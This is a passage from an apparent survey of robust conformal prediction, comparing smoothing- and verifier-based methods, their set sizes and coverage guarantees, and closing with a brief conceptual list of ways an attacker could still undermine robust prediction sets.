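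The allowance can be large. With 256 noisy copies, a standard inequality guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the average of scores ranging from 0 to 1 is within about 0.12 of its true value. Allowing for that error in both places adds up to almost a quarter of the scale. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the corrected method often produces trivial sets, which contain every label. It also notes that the original method had performed well empirically, so the flaw in the proof may not have affected the observed coverage.

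*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses verifiers, which bound a network's output over a region of inputs, instead of noise. This also works for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. However, loose bounds on the scores make the prediction sets larger.

### Smaller sets and fewer samples

Later methods keep the smoothing but use it more efficiently. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) works directly with the averaged scores and also covers binary data, which it smooths by flipping entries at random. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduces the calculation to one certificate for a binary outcome. Such papers compare methods by average set size because the methods all guarantee the same coverage.

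*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) adds noise to each image only once. Suppose the true label of a clean image is in the set with probability $\beta$ over the random noise. By the randomised-smoothing bound, an attack can lower this probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - \epsilon/\sigma)$. The bound is convex in $\beta$, so it also holds for the average coverage over all images. The cost in set size then comes from calibrating for a higher coverage than the one wanted:

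| Attack length relative to the noise, $\epsilon/\sigma$ | Clean coverage needed for 90% under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.25 | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 98.9% |

Going from 90% to 96.3% may add few labels if the classifier's probabilities fall off quickly after the first label or two, but it may add many if they are spread over a lot of classes.

Using one noisy copy saves computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Earlier smoothing methods guarantee that a label in the clean image's ordinary set stays in the attacked image's robust set. With one copy, this holds only on average over the noise. *One Sample is Enough* notes that an attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed, so the system has to draw new noise after the attacker has chosen the input.

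An informed attacker still has options against a valid robust set. The guarantee holds on average over images, so an attacker who can choose which image to submit may pick one whose true label the set already misses. The attacker can also perturb an image beyond the assumed radius or tamper with the calibration data. Because the guarantee does not limit set size, an attacker can also make the model less certain about legitimate images until the sets are too large to be useful, or until the people who review large sets are overwhelmed.
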